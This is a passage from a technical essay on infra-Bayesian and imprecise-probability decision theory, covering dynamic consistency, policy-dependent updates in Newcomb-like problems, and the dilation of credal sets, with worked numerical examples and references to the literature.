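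A Bayesian cannot get stuck like this in the coin problem, because it can improve each branch separately. Taking a minimum over several distributions makes the best choice in one branch depend on the choice in the other.

Sensible revisions can be harmful in combination because of the same link between branches. Suppose an agent sees how a fair coin lands and can then stay with its usual action or switch. In environment X, staying yields 0.3 and switching yields 0.7. In environment Y, staying yields 1 and switching yields 0. The coin doesn't affect these payoffs, and the agent has no probabilities for X and Y.

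| Switches after | Value in X | Value in Y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither result | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| heads only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tails only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both results | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

An agent plans never to switch. After seeing heads, it updates on the assumption that it would have stayed after tails, and finds that switching raises the worst case from 0.3 to 0.5. It would reason the same way after tails. Judged by its prior belief, either revision alone improves the plan. But an agent that would switch after either result is following a policy worth 0, less than the original plan.

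The off-event payoff must therefore come from what the agent would actually do on the other branch. A plan it would have abandoned there gives the wrong g. An agent that starts with a maximin policy avoids both difficulties, because no single change improves on that policy and the agent has no reason to leave it after any observation.

### Working backward from the end

Finding such a policy is the computationally demanding part. Backward induction starts with the last decisions, and in the coin problem both decisions are last. The agent cannot settle them separately, because the better word after heads depends on what it would have said after tails. To evaluate one branch, the agent needs an offset from the other, and that offset depends on a choice it has not yet made.

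In the original problem, saying "tails" after tails is never worse than saying "heads", so the agent can fix that choice and then work out what to say after heads. This no longer works if REVERSE HEADS gives a reward of 0.6 for saying "heads" after tails. "Tails" is then the better word under COPY and "heads" is better under REVERSE HEADS, so the agent has to compare all four policies.

In general, the agent may have to compare every policy in the tree. The walker with ten possible forecasts and two actions would again have to compare 1,024 policies, instead of making the ten choices that backward induction required. *Belief functions and decision theory* treats full knowledge of one's policy as a theoretical gold standard that real agents do not meet.

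### Randomized policies

The guarantee also depends on which policies the agent may choose from. In the original coin problem, private randomization raises the best worst-case value from 0.5 to 0.625, as mentioned earlier. To see why, let the agent say "tails" after tails, and "heads" with probability p after heads. The policy's expected value is

0.5 + 0.5p in COPY, and 0.25 + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.5p in REVERSE HEADS.

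As p rises, the value in COPY increases and the value in REVERSE HEADS decreases. The worst-case value is highest when the two values are equal, at p = 1/4.

Updating on heads leaves the two expressions unchanged, because the offsets of 0.5 and 0.25 preserve what the agent would have earned on tails. The agent still wants to say "heads" one time in four. Full conditioning drops the offsets and leaves values of p in COPY and 1 − p in REVERSE HEADS. The agent would then say "heads" half the time, and its whole policy would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.625.

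The infra-Bayesian agent also follows its own random draw. Suppose it draws a number from 1 to 4 and plans to say "heads" only on a 1. The coin lands heads and the agent draws a 1, which together had a probability of 1/8. Its offset is 0.5 in COPY, all from the tails branch, and 0.625 in REVERSE HEADS, with 0.25 from the tails branch and 0.375 from the other three numbers. Saying "heads" gives 0.625 in both environments, while saying "tails" gives only 0.5 in COPY, so the agent says "heads" as planned.

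All this assumes that the environment cannot respond to the draw, which Appel and Kosoy decline to assume. An agent that randomizes can also still be stuck with a poor plan. In the version where REVERSE HEADS pays 0.6, suppose an agent always says "heads" after tails and says "heads" four times in five after heads. Its policy is worth 0.4 in both environments. Any change to its behaviour on only one branch lowers the worst case, although the best randomized policy is again worth 0.625.

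### When someone predicts the policy

So far, the agent's behaviour on one branch has not affected what it would receive on another. In some problems, a predictor creates such an effect. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value is $4,950 for a policy of paying and $0 for a policy of refusing.

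According to *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, an agent that has seen heads refuses to pay under both evidential decision theory and causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. An offset alone does not change that. Suppose the agent planned to pay and holds a single distribution, under which tails would have brought $10,000. After heads, the heads branch has a weight of 0.5, and the offset is $5,000. Paying is worth −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0 + $5,000 = $5,000. The agent still refuses because the offset adds the same amount to both options.

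The agent pays because of an offset that varies with its policy. A belief function allows this because it holds a separate set of a-measures for each policy. The tails branch contributes $5,000 under the policy of paying and nothing under the policy of refusing, since the predictor would have foreseen the refusal. After heads, the agent compares $4,950 with $0 and pays. The utility function g is the same in both calculations, and only the probability of receiving the $10,000 differs.

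This is also why normalization has to use the same two numbers for every policy. If the agent normalized each policy's a-measure separately, it would subtract $5,000 from the value of paying and $0 from the value of refusing. After dividing each result by 0.5, it would get −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it would refuse.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent's two policies, paying and refusing, have the same offset but different weights. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and takes it to town only after predicting that it will pay on arrival. Appel gives the driver an accuracy of 99 percent. Dying in the desert has a utility of 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. The agent updates on being alive in town. The histories in which it died go into the offset at a utility of 0, so both policies have an offset of 0. Paying keeps a weight of 0.99 and is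 worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, while refusing keeps a weight of 0.01 and is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the agent pays. If it had rescaled each policy's weight to 1, it would have compared 0.4 with 0.5 and refused.

Both quantities vary in the XOR blackmail problem. A house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only in two cases: there are no termites and the owner would pay, or there are termites and the owner would refuse. An owner who would pay therefore nearly always gets the letter, while an owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites.

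| Problem | Policy | Weight on what the agent observed | Payoff there | Offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | 0.5 | −$100 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | pay | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.396 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| XOR blackmail | pay | 0.99 | −$1,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,990 |
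| XOR blackmail | refuse | 0.01 | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |

The formal theory does not allow negative offsets, but converting the dollar amounts to a scale from 0 to 1 would fix this without changing any ranking. The owner who reads the letter does $990 better by refusing. Conditioning on the letter separately under each policy would favor paying, since it compares a $1,000 loss from paying with a $1 million loss from refusing. But paying does not remove any termites and only changes the conditions under which the letter arrives.

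In each problem the agent makes the choice that its best policy prescribed at the start. A second theorem in *Belief functions and decision theory* covers such cases in general. It applies to any set of environments that respond to the agent's policy, as long as there is a common limit on how strongly they respond to changes in the distant future. The agent can turn this set into a belief function whose best policies are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. If the set has only one member, this is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

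These results assume a belief that already describes the predictor correctly. The post calls its treatment of these problems "cheating, in a sense" for that reason, and presents learning the right description as the more interesting question. Dynamic consistency cannot correct a wrong description. An agent convinced that the driver ignores its policy will plan to refuse and then refuse, which is dynamically consistent.

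### Treating predictions as environments

An ordinary environment responds to the agent's actions but has no access to its policy. Practical algorithms are easier to develop for this more restrictive form, so it is useful to translate predictor problems into it. Appel and Kosoy do this by creating one environment for each policy that the predictor might have predicted. The agent assigns no probabilities to these environments. If it acts against an environment's prediction, the history ends in an imaginary outcome of very high utility, which they call Nirvana. An environment with a wrong prediction therefore looks attractive to the agent and is seldom the worst case.

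*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* treats acting against the prediction as a contradiction with zero loss, which is a payoff of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In counterfactual mugging, if losing $100 has a payoff of 0 and gaining $10,000 has a payoff of 1, then breaking even has a payoff of about 0.01.

| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
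|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Agent refuses | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The worst case for each policy comes from the environment that predicts it correctly. After heads, the offset is 0.5 in the environment that predicts payment and about 0.005 in the one that predicts refusal, whatever the agent now does. The translation has made the offset depend on the environment in the set rather than on the agent's policy, so the update for a fixed g applies and the agent pays.

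The translation preserves a problem if the agent still has a chance to act against the prediction when the predictor gets its policy wrong. In counterfactual mugging that chance is one half. In the blackmail problem it is 99 in 100, the chance that an owner whom the blackmailer wrongly expects to pay gets the letter. But a driver who wrongly expects the hitchhiker to refuse leaves it in the desert, where it cannot pay. If the driver is 99 percent accurate, the agent still reaches town one time in a hundred, so if Nirvana has utility N, paying has an expected utility of 0.01 × N in the environment where the driver expects refusal. For N = 100 this is 1, and the worst case for paying is 0.396, as it should be. For N = 1 the worst case falls to 0.01, against 0.005 for refusing, and Appel warns that small changes to such a problem can produce the wrong choice. If the driver is perfect, the agent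 never reaches town in that environment, so both policies have utility 0 there however large N is, and the agent is indifferent between paying and refusing.

Gelb's sequence states the requirement formally, under the name pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy such that any other policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with that policy is also optimal. The hitchhiker problem is not pseudocausal when the driver predicts perfectly. An agent that would refuse to pay always dies in the desert. That outcome is compatible with a policy of paying, because the agent never reaches town, but refusing is far from optimal.

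The translation causes the difficulty. A belief function with a separate set for each policy can represent the perfect driver. Paying has weight 1 on reaching town and is worth 0.4, while refusing has weight 0 on reaching town and is worth 0.

Repetition can also help if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. In one version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent sees two boxes, one holding $1,000. The predictor puts $1 million in the other if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise the predictor fills it only by mistake, with a small probability ε. In a single round, the worst case for an agent that would take only the full box is a predictor that wrongly expects it to take both. That predictor usually leaves the box empty, so the agent rarely has a chance to contradict the prediction. But over n rounds, the chance that such a predictor never fills the box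 by mistake is (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.01, this is about 5 percent after 300 rounds. As the number of rounds grows, a predictor that keeps making this wrong prediction is no longer the worst case, and taking only the full box becomes the best policy in the translated problem too.

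## Dilation: when any result widens the interval

Under full conditioning, some experiments leave an agent less certain about an event whichever result it sees. Statisticians call this dilation, and it can happen with just two coins.

The first coin is fair. The second lands heads with probability p, and the agent has no information about p, so its credal set contains one distribution for every p from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both coins, and neither toss affects the other. Let M be the event that the coins match. Under the distribution with bias p, its probability is

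1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − p) = 1/2.

The p cancels, so M has probability exactly 1/2 under every distribution in the set. If the agent sees the fair coin land heads, the coins match only if the second coin also landed heads, so the probability of M becomes p. If the fair coin lands tails, the probability becomes 1 − p. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, either result widens the agent's probability for M from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

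Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed the effect in 1993, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, review the results. An experiment dilates an event A if, for every possible result B,

lower(A | B) ≤ lower(A) ≤ upper(A) ≤ upper(A | B),

and at least one of the two outer inequalities is strict for every B. Here lower(A | B) and upper(A | B) are the lowest and highest conditional probabilities of A across the set. The dilation is strict if both outer inequalities are strict, as they are for M. The same definition applies to payoff functions, with lower and upper expectations in place of probabilities.

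### Which sets dilate

Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that an experiment with only two results, B and not B, can dilate A only if some distribution in the set makes A and B independent. If B instead made A more likely under every distribution, then "not B" would make A less likely under every distribution, and the upper probability of A would fall. In the two-coin set, the distribution with p = 1/2 makes M independent of the fair coin.

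They also give a condition that guarantees strict dilation. Each result must be evidence against A under some distribution that attains the lower probability of A, and evidence for A under some distribution that attains the upper probability. Conditioning on the result then moves the first distribution's probability for A below the old minimum and the second's above the old maximum. In the two-coin set, every distribution gives M a probability of 1/2 and so attains both bounds. Heads is evidence against M if p is below 1/2 and for M if p is above 1/2, and the reverse holds for tails, so the set meets the condition.

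Dilation can occur even when ignorance is only partial, as with the earlier agent that gives weight 0.9 to a distribution π and treats the remaining 0.1 as completely unknown. If A and B are independent under π and each has probability 1/2, the agent's interval for A is [0.45, 0.55] before it learns whether B occurred and about [0.41, 0.59] afterward, whichever the result. For sets of this form, Wasserman and Seidenfeld find that dilation occurs whenever the two events are close enough to independent under π.

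Whether a set of probability distributions dilates depends on its shape rather than its size. For sets built around the uniform distribution on an interval, Wasserman and Seidenfeld find that the only standard shape that never dilates is the one that limits the ratio between a density's highest and lowest values. Even these sets can dilate once the agent can toss coins. Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If an independent coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, the event "rain and heads" has a probability between 0.42 and 0.56. A second independent coin, this one fair, matches that event if it lands heads when the event happens or tails when it does not. The probability of a match is exactly 1/2 before the agent sees the fair coin. Afterwards it is [0.42, 0.56] if the coin landed heads and [0.44, 0.58] if it landed tails. They prove that independent coins can always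 produce dilation in this way from an event that lacks an exact probability. An agent that believes in fair coins must therefore have exact probabilities for everything if it is never to dilate.

Dilation is less of a problem when the data are noisy. In one of their examples, an agent divides the possible biases of a coin into k equal ranges and gives each range a probability of 1/k, but has no view about how that probability is spread within a range. It then sees one toss. With ten ranges, only the fifth and sixth dilate. With a hundred, only the fiftieth and fifty-first do, and together they cover 2 percent of the possible biases.

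### Paying not to look

Dilation can change what a maximin agent does. Suppose the agent has 0.4, which it can keep or spend on a bet that pays 1 if the coins match. If it decides before seeing either coin, the bet has an expected payoff of 0.5 under every distribution, 0.1 more than keeping the money, so the agent bets.

Now suppose the agent sees the fair coin first and applies full conditioning. The bet is worth p after heads and 1 − p after tails, and the worst case is 0 either way, so the agent keeps its 0.4. If it can foresee this, it will pay up to 0.1 not to see the coin, even though the information is free and the agent need not use it.

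An expected-utility maximiser never behaves like this. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that such an agent does at least as well on average by looking at free evidence before it decides, a result Frank Ramsey had reached earlier. Seidenfeld and Isaac Levi pointed out to Good that his argument fails for sets of probabilities because of dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention that Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann accepted this consequence in their work on expert systems and suggested not gathering information that leads to dilation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016) think that part of Good's result can still hold for sets of probabilities.

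Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, proves that a single agent always prefers more information to less exactly when dynamic consistency holds in the direction that Appel and Kosoy require, from later choice back to plan. The agent with the coins violates this condition because it prefers to keep its money after heads, but beforehand it valued "keep after heads, bet after tails" at 0.2 and "bet either way" at 0.5.

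Galanis also defines a weaker requirement, under which the agent must prefer some mixture of more and less information to less information alone. The coin bet fails this too, because mixing more and less information in proportions a and 1 − a gives the agent 0.4 × a + 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.5 − 0.1a, which is below 0.5 for any a greater than 0.

### White's argument against imprecise credences

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue that imprecise credences, meaning degrees of belief that only a set of probabilities can represent, are irrational. His puzzle, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with a proposition about which you know nothing. White writes the proposition on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you cannot tell which side is heads, then tosses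 it, and it lands with the proposition facing up. He asks how probable it is that the coin landed heads.

The coin landed heads if the proposition is true and tails if it is false, so your probability for heads must equal your probability for the proposition, which is the interval [0, 1]. If the negation had landed uppermost, your probability for heads would also be [0, 1]. This is the two-coin problem with the evidence and the question exchanged. Here you learn that there is a match and ask how the fair coin landed, instead of learning how the fair coin landed and asking whether there is a match.

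White objects that the side facing up seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads, if you know nothing about the proposition. He also appeals to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires your present credence to match the credence you expect to have later. You know before the toss that your credence in heads will soon be [0, 1], so by this principle it should be [0, 1] already, even though the coin is fair.

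Defenders of imprecise credences answer the complaint about relevance by saying that the evidence is irrelevant only to someone who gives the proposition a probability of exactly 1/2. For anyone else, it favours heads or tails. Suppose the members of a panel each have an exact probability for the proposition, but disagree about what it is. They all start by giving heads a probability of 1/2 and reasonably update by Bayes' rule, yet their probabilities for heads end up spread across the whole interval. Levi held that one person's opinions can conflict in the same way as a group's.

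According to the encyclopedia, James Joyce (2011) and others answer the objection from Reflection by arguing that an interval leaves out too much of the belief. Each distribution in the set satisfies Reflection, because its present probability is the average of its possible future ones. The two future credal states also differ as sets, although they give the same interval for heads. In the two-coin problem, the distribution with p = 0.9 gives M a probability of 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, a reversal that is lost when both results are written as [0, 1].

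Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's defence fails because the standard account of imprecise credences, combined with Reflection, can still lead to inconsistent beliefs in White's case. Supporters of that account would have to give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or concede that the rational credences in this case are precise. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum (2015) attribute part of the strangeness to what you learn in White's case, which is that one thing is true if and only if another is. Conditioning on such a statement is unintuitive even with exact probabilities.

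The statistician Constantinos Goutis, in a comment printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, suggested that dilation reveals uncertainty instead of creating it. The two-coin problem supports this. Before the toss, M has an exact probability, but "M and heads" has probability p/2, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. "M and tails" has probability (1 − p)/2, with the same range. The two uncertainties cancel when the probabilities are added, and looking at the fair coin separates them. The exact value of 1/2 for M came from the symmetry of the problem and did not mean that the agent had much evidence.

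Wasserman and Seidenfeld add that how serious dilation is depends on what the set represents. If the set is an incomplete description of a single exact probability, dilation fades as the agent works out its opinion more fully. But if it completely describes the agent's belief, the agent has nothing left to work out and the dilation remains, which Wasserman found unacceptable. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, propose adding further credal sets over the first one, and conjecture that the highest levels converge to a uniform distribution over the original set. With uniform weights on p, M would keep a probability of 1/2 after either result. But the agent would then have weights over its set, so its uncertainty would no longer be Knightian.

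The replies to White make dilation easier to accept as a state of belief, but the agent still refuses the bet after seeing the coin. Panel members who had all agreed to bet would now disagree, and a maximin agent would follow the most pessimistic of them.

### Rules that narrow the interval

Other update rules can avoid dilation, but sometimes have worse drawbacks. Gong and Meng compare full conditioning with Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule. The infra-Bayesian update gives Dempster's rule when g = 1 and the Geometric rule, which is a ratio of lower probabilities, when g = 0.

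One of their test cases is the puzzle of the three prisoners. A governor has pardoned one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, at random. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard, who never lies, names one. If A is the one with the pardon, the guard can name either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. Another case is an invented election poll that asks for people's candidate and party. In it, 40 percent of people answer both questions, 20 percent name only a party, 20 percent name only a candidate, and 20 percent answer neither. The figures are symmetric between the candidates and between the parties, so these intervals are the same whichever answer arrives:

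| | Before | Full conditioning | Dempster's rule (g = 1) | Geometric rule (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has the pardon, after the guard's answer | 1/3 | [0, 1/2] | 1/2 | 0 |
| A voter supports Clinton, after learning the voter's party | [0.30, 0.70] | [0.17, 0.83] | [0.29, 0.71] | [0.33, 0.67] |

Under full conditioning both events dilate. Whatever the guard says, Dempster's rule raises A's probability of survival and the Geometric rule lowers it to zero. Gong and Meng call a shift like this a sure loss, because an agent that treats the probabilities as betting prices can accept bets that guarantee a loss. Before asking, A thinks he will die with probability 2/3, so he might pay 0.65 for a bet that returns 1 if he dies. After the guard's answer, he would pay 0.45 under Dempster's rule for a bet that returns 1 if he lives. Together the bets cost 1.10 and return 1 whether he lives or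 dies.

Dempster's rule gets this result by assuming, after each answer, that a guard free to choose would always have given that answer. The assumption used when the guard names B therefore contradicts the one used when he names C.

Gong and Meng prove that the interval from full conditioning always contains those from the other two rules. Full conditioning never causes a sure loss and never narrows an interval after every result, but it is the rule most prone to dilation. If one of the other two rules dilates an event in an experiment with two results, the other must narrow it. This theorem assumes the first requirement for a convex capacity, which the two-coin set fails. The lower probabilities of "M or heads" and "M and heads" add up to only 1/2, while those of M and heads taken separately add up to 1. In this set, the other two rules both dilate M to [0, 1], as full conditioning does.

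Gong and Meng's example of a boxer and a wrestler shows that the right rule can depend on how the news arrived. Nobody knows who will win the fight, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that the boxer won if and only if the coin landed heads. Full conditioning leaves the boxer's chance of winning at [0, 1] and dilates the chance of heads from 1/2 to [0, 1]. Dempster's rule keeps the chance of heads at 1/2 and gives the boxer a chance of 1/2. Gong and Meng think full conditioning makes sense if the witness saw both events and noticed that they agreed, and Dempster's rule makes sense if the witness knew that the coin decides the fight.

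They also find dilation troubling if the interval is an estimate of some true probability. If the bounds are betting prices, they regard it as much less serious than a sure loss, because the agent merely declines bets. But declining can still leave the agent worse off. In the coin bet, an agent that refuses after either result guarantees itself 0.4, when it could have had 0.5.

Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, study the opposite effect, in which every result narrows the interval. Full conditioning cannot produce this effect in an experiment with finitely many results. If a distribution attains the lower probability of A, that probability is an average of the distribution's conditional probabilities for A, so after at least one result its probability for A is no higher than before. That result cannot raise the lower bound, and a similar argument shows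 that some result cannot reduce the upper bound. The exception they find needs infinitely many results and an interval that excludes its endpoints, so it cannot occur with closed credal sets. In their example, the probability of an event initially lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, and every result narrows it to a single value in that range. Across the possible results, these values come arbitrarily close to both 0.4 and 0.6.

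Intervals can shrink in other ways. An agent can pick a single distribution from the set, such as the one with maximum entropy, or a group can repeatedly average its members' opinions until they agree. Caprio and Seidenfeld also discuss deliberate forgetting. In the two-coin problem, if an agent forgets how the fair coin landed, its interval shrinks from [0, 1] back to 1/2.

### The bet under the infra-Bayesian update

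The infra-Bayesian update preserves the bet without narrowing the set. Suppose the agent plans to bet whichever way the fair coin lands, and it lands heads. The tails branch had a probability of 1/2, and on it the coins would have matched with probability 1 − p. The offset is therefore 0.5 × (1 − p). Betting after heads contributes 0.5 × p, so the total is

0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

and p cancels as it did before the toss. If the agent keeps its money instead, it gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from the heads branch, and nothing cancels the p in the offset. The table gives both choices after heads for each plan the agent might have had for tails. Each sum adds the heads branch to the offset.

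| Plan for tails | Choice after heads | p = 0 | p = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet | bet | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bet | keep 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| keep 0.4 | bet | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 |
| keep 0.4 | keep 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

An agent that planned to bet still bets. The bets on the two branches insure each other, because the one after heads does well when p is high and the one after tails does well when p is low. Keeping the money on one branch would leave the other bet uninsured. The offset records how each distribution does on the other branch, information that an interval leaves out, according to Joyce's reply.

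An agent that planned to keep its money either way also sticks to its plan, because its worst case is 0.4 if it does and 0.2 if it switches. This is another stable but inferior plan, and an agent that starts with the maximin policy avoids it.

### What the updated values mean

The update removes the harm that dilation did to the plan, but it does not give a better answer to the question of how likely the coins are to match, now that the fair coin has landed heads.

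The lower value of M is the normalized worst-case value of a payoff of 1 if the coins match. The upper value is 1 minus the worst-case value of a payoff of 1 if they do not. For an ordinary credal set these are the lower and upper probabilities. After heads in the two-coin problem, they depend on the payoff that the agent assumes on tails:

| Off-event payoff g, on tails | Lower value of M | Upper value of M |
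|---|---|---|
| the same number in every state | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the coins match, 0 if not | 1 | 1 |
| 0 if the coins match, 1 if not | 0 | 0 |

With a constant g, every distribution has the same offset, and normalization removes it, leaving the interval from full conditioning. If g pays on a match, the offset is 0.5 × (1 − p), and a payoff of 1 on a match has a raw value of 0.5 under every distribution. A sure payoff of 1 also has a worst-case value of 0.5, under p = 1, so both are worth 1 after normalization. A payoff of 1 if the coins do not match has a raw value of 1 − p and a worst case of 0, so the upper value of M is also 1.

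Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore see the same coin land heads and end up with opposite values for M, 1 for the agent that had planned to bet on a match and 0 for the one that had planned to bet against it. Each agent's value would be the same if the coin had landed tails. If the values were probabilities, the first agent's would move from 1/2 to 1 whatever it saw, which is a sure loss in Gong and Meng's sense. But neither agent has any evidence about whether the coins match. As with the bet on red in the urn, a value of 1 means only that, given the plan for tails, the bet has as good a worst case as a sure payoff of 1.

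Suppose the agent has 0.9 instead of 0.4, and the bet costs all of it. Keeping the money either way guarantees 0.9, while betting either way is worth only 0.5. An agent that had nevertheless planned to bet either way would still bet after heads, because betting is then worth 0.5 in the worst case and keeping the money only 0.45. These values rank continuations of a particular plan and do not measure how strongly the evidence supports M, so the bet does not imply that the agent considers a match at least 90 percent likely. The interval [0, 1] from full conditioning is more informative about the evidence, because it correctly reflects that the agent knows nothing about the second coin.

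### When free information can hurt

An agent that chooses among whole policies never has a reason to avoid free information that it may ignore. Suppose it can either act now or make an observation first. For any action it could take now, there is a policy of observing and then taking that action whatever it observes. If payoffs depend only on the state and the action, this policy has the same payoff as the immediate action in every state, and so the same worst-case value. Observing first also allows policies that respond to the observation, so the best policy that observes first is worth at least as much as the best immediate action.

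The infra-Bayesian agent can rely on this comparison because it will carry out the policy it chose. The policy of betting on M whatever the result is available to both agents, but the agent that uses full conditioning cannot count on itself to follow it.

In the coin problem, seeing the fair coin is worth 0 to the infra-Bayesian agent, because the best policy is worth 0.5 with or without the observation. Seeing both coins would be worth 0.2, because the agent could then bet only when they matched, earning 1 half the time and 0.4 otherwise, for an expected value of 0.7 under every p.

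The argument fails if other people react to the agent being informed. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described such a case in 1971. Suppose two people each own 100, a fair coin will decide which of them loses everything, and both value wealth at its square root. If they agree beforehand to share what is left, each has 50 for certain, with a utility of about 7.1. If someone announces the result before they can agree, the lucky one has no reason to share, so each person's expected utility before the announcement is only 5. Ignoring the announcement does not help the unlucky one, because the other person has heard it too. Galanis notes that Edward Schlee (2001) proved a more general result for risk-averse expected-utility maximisers, and a companion paper by Galanis extends it to ambiguity-averse agents.

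The same can happen with the coin bet. Suppose the bookmaker sees the agent look at the fair coin, suspects that it has learned something useful and withdraws the offer. The agent can then no longer bet either way and is left with its 0.4. An infra-Bayesian agent that expects this would also pay up to 0.1 not to look.

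## Other ways to reconcile plans with later choices

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plans but gives up consequentialism, since its choice after heads depends on what it would have won on tails. Other proposals give up something else. In the earlier example of Ellsberg's urn, a maximin agent cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. The conflict is general, and the argument for it has three steps. Let f and f′ be two continuations inside an event A, and let g and k be two payoff functions for the states outside it.

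1. Suppose that beforehand the agent prefers a plan paying f inside A and g outside to a plan paying f′ inside A and g outside. By dynamic consistency, it still has this preference after observing A.
2. By consequentialism, payoffs outside A no longer matter, so the agent now also prefers f with k to f′ with k.
3. By dynamic consistency in the other direction, it already preferred f with k to f′ with k beforehand.

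The agent's original ranking of f and f′ therefore cannot depend on the payoff that both plans share outside A. This is the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Lapied and Toquebeuf call the implication a "folk theorem" of decision theory. The maximin agent's choices in the urn example violate the sure-thing principle.

The argument also assumes that the agent values a plan only by its outcome in each state, regardless of the order in which information arrives. Hanany and Klibanoff call this assumption reduction. An agent must drop or weaken at least one of maximin preferences, reduction, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency after every event.

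Dropping consequentialism does not let a dynamically consistent agent have Ellsberg's preferences if it keeps the rest of Savage's framework. Epstein and Le Breton (1993) showed this in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*. In Hanany and Klibanoff's account of the result, the agent's preferences after A may depend on g, the plan's payoff outside A. The agent prefers f to f′ after A exactly when it previously preferred f on A and g elsewhere to f′ on A and g elsewhere. It must also satisfy all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, both before and after the news. Such an agent need not maximize expected utility, but it acts on a single probability distribution and judges each payoff function only by how probable it makes each payoff. Ellsberg's preferences fit no single distribution, so the agent cannot have them.

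The infra-Bayesian update ranks continuations in this way, so an agent with Ellsberg's preferences must break one of the other axioms. It breaks Savage's requirement that the size of the prize should not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Suppose a yellow marble pays 0.4 whichever bet the agent makes. For a prize of 1, the raw worst-case value is 1/3 for a bet on red and about 0.27 for a bet on blue. For a prize of 0.6, red falls to 0.2 but blue stays at about 0.27, because its worst case is an urn with no blue marbles, where all the value comes from yellow. After learning that the marble is not yellow, the agent therefore bets on red for the larger prize and on blue for the smaller one.

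### Sets that fit the order of the news

An agent can keep maximin choice, consequentialism and full conditioning if it restricts the credal sets it starts with. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, require the set to be rectangular. When the agent will learn only whether A occurred, this means that for any three distributions p, q and r in the set, the distribution

p(A) × q(· | A) + p(not A) × r(· | not A)

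is also in the set. The agent can take the probability of A from one member, the conditional probabilities inside A from another and those outside A from a third, and the combination is always a member too.

On such a set the worst case comes apart into separate pieces. Let F be the worst-case value of f after full conditioning on A, and let G be the worst-case value of g after full conditioning on "not A". The plan that pays f inside A and g outside has the worst-case value

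h(Lf + (1 − L)g) = the minimum of p(A) × F + (1 − p(A)) × G over all p in the set.

G is the same for every continuation f. If every distribution gives A a positive probability, a higher F raises the expression for every p, and so raises its minimum. The infra-Bayesian update ranks continuations by the left-hand side, and full conditioning ranks them by F. The two rules therefore rank continuations the same way on a rectangular set, whatever g is.

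Full conditioning and the normalized infra-Bayesian update can still give different values. If p(A) ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and G is 0.5, a sure payoff of 0.5 after A is worth 0.5 under full conditioning but 0.8 under the infra-Bayesian update. The values agree if every distribution gives A the same probability.

Epstein and Schneider also prove a converse. They fix a schedule on which information arrives and assume an agent that chooses by maximin at every stage and satisfies consequentialism, along with some less contentious conditions. This agent is dynamically consistent on that schedule if and only if its set is rectangular for the schedule and it uses full conditioning. Hanany and Klibanoff find that the most inclusive versions of their own rules, discussed below, also reduce to full conditioning when the set is rectangular.

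Some problems have rectangular sets from the outset. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a random walk moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the agent knows only that the probability of moving up lies in some interval, say 0.4 to 0.6. If that probability can differ from step to step, any combination of values from the interval is possible, so the set is rectangular. The same is true whenever the agent specifies its uncertainty one step at a time.

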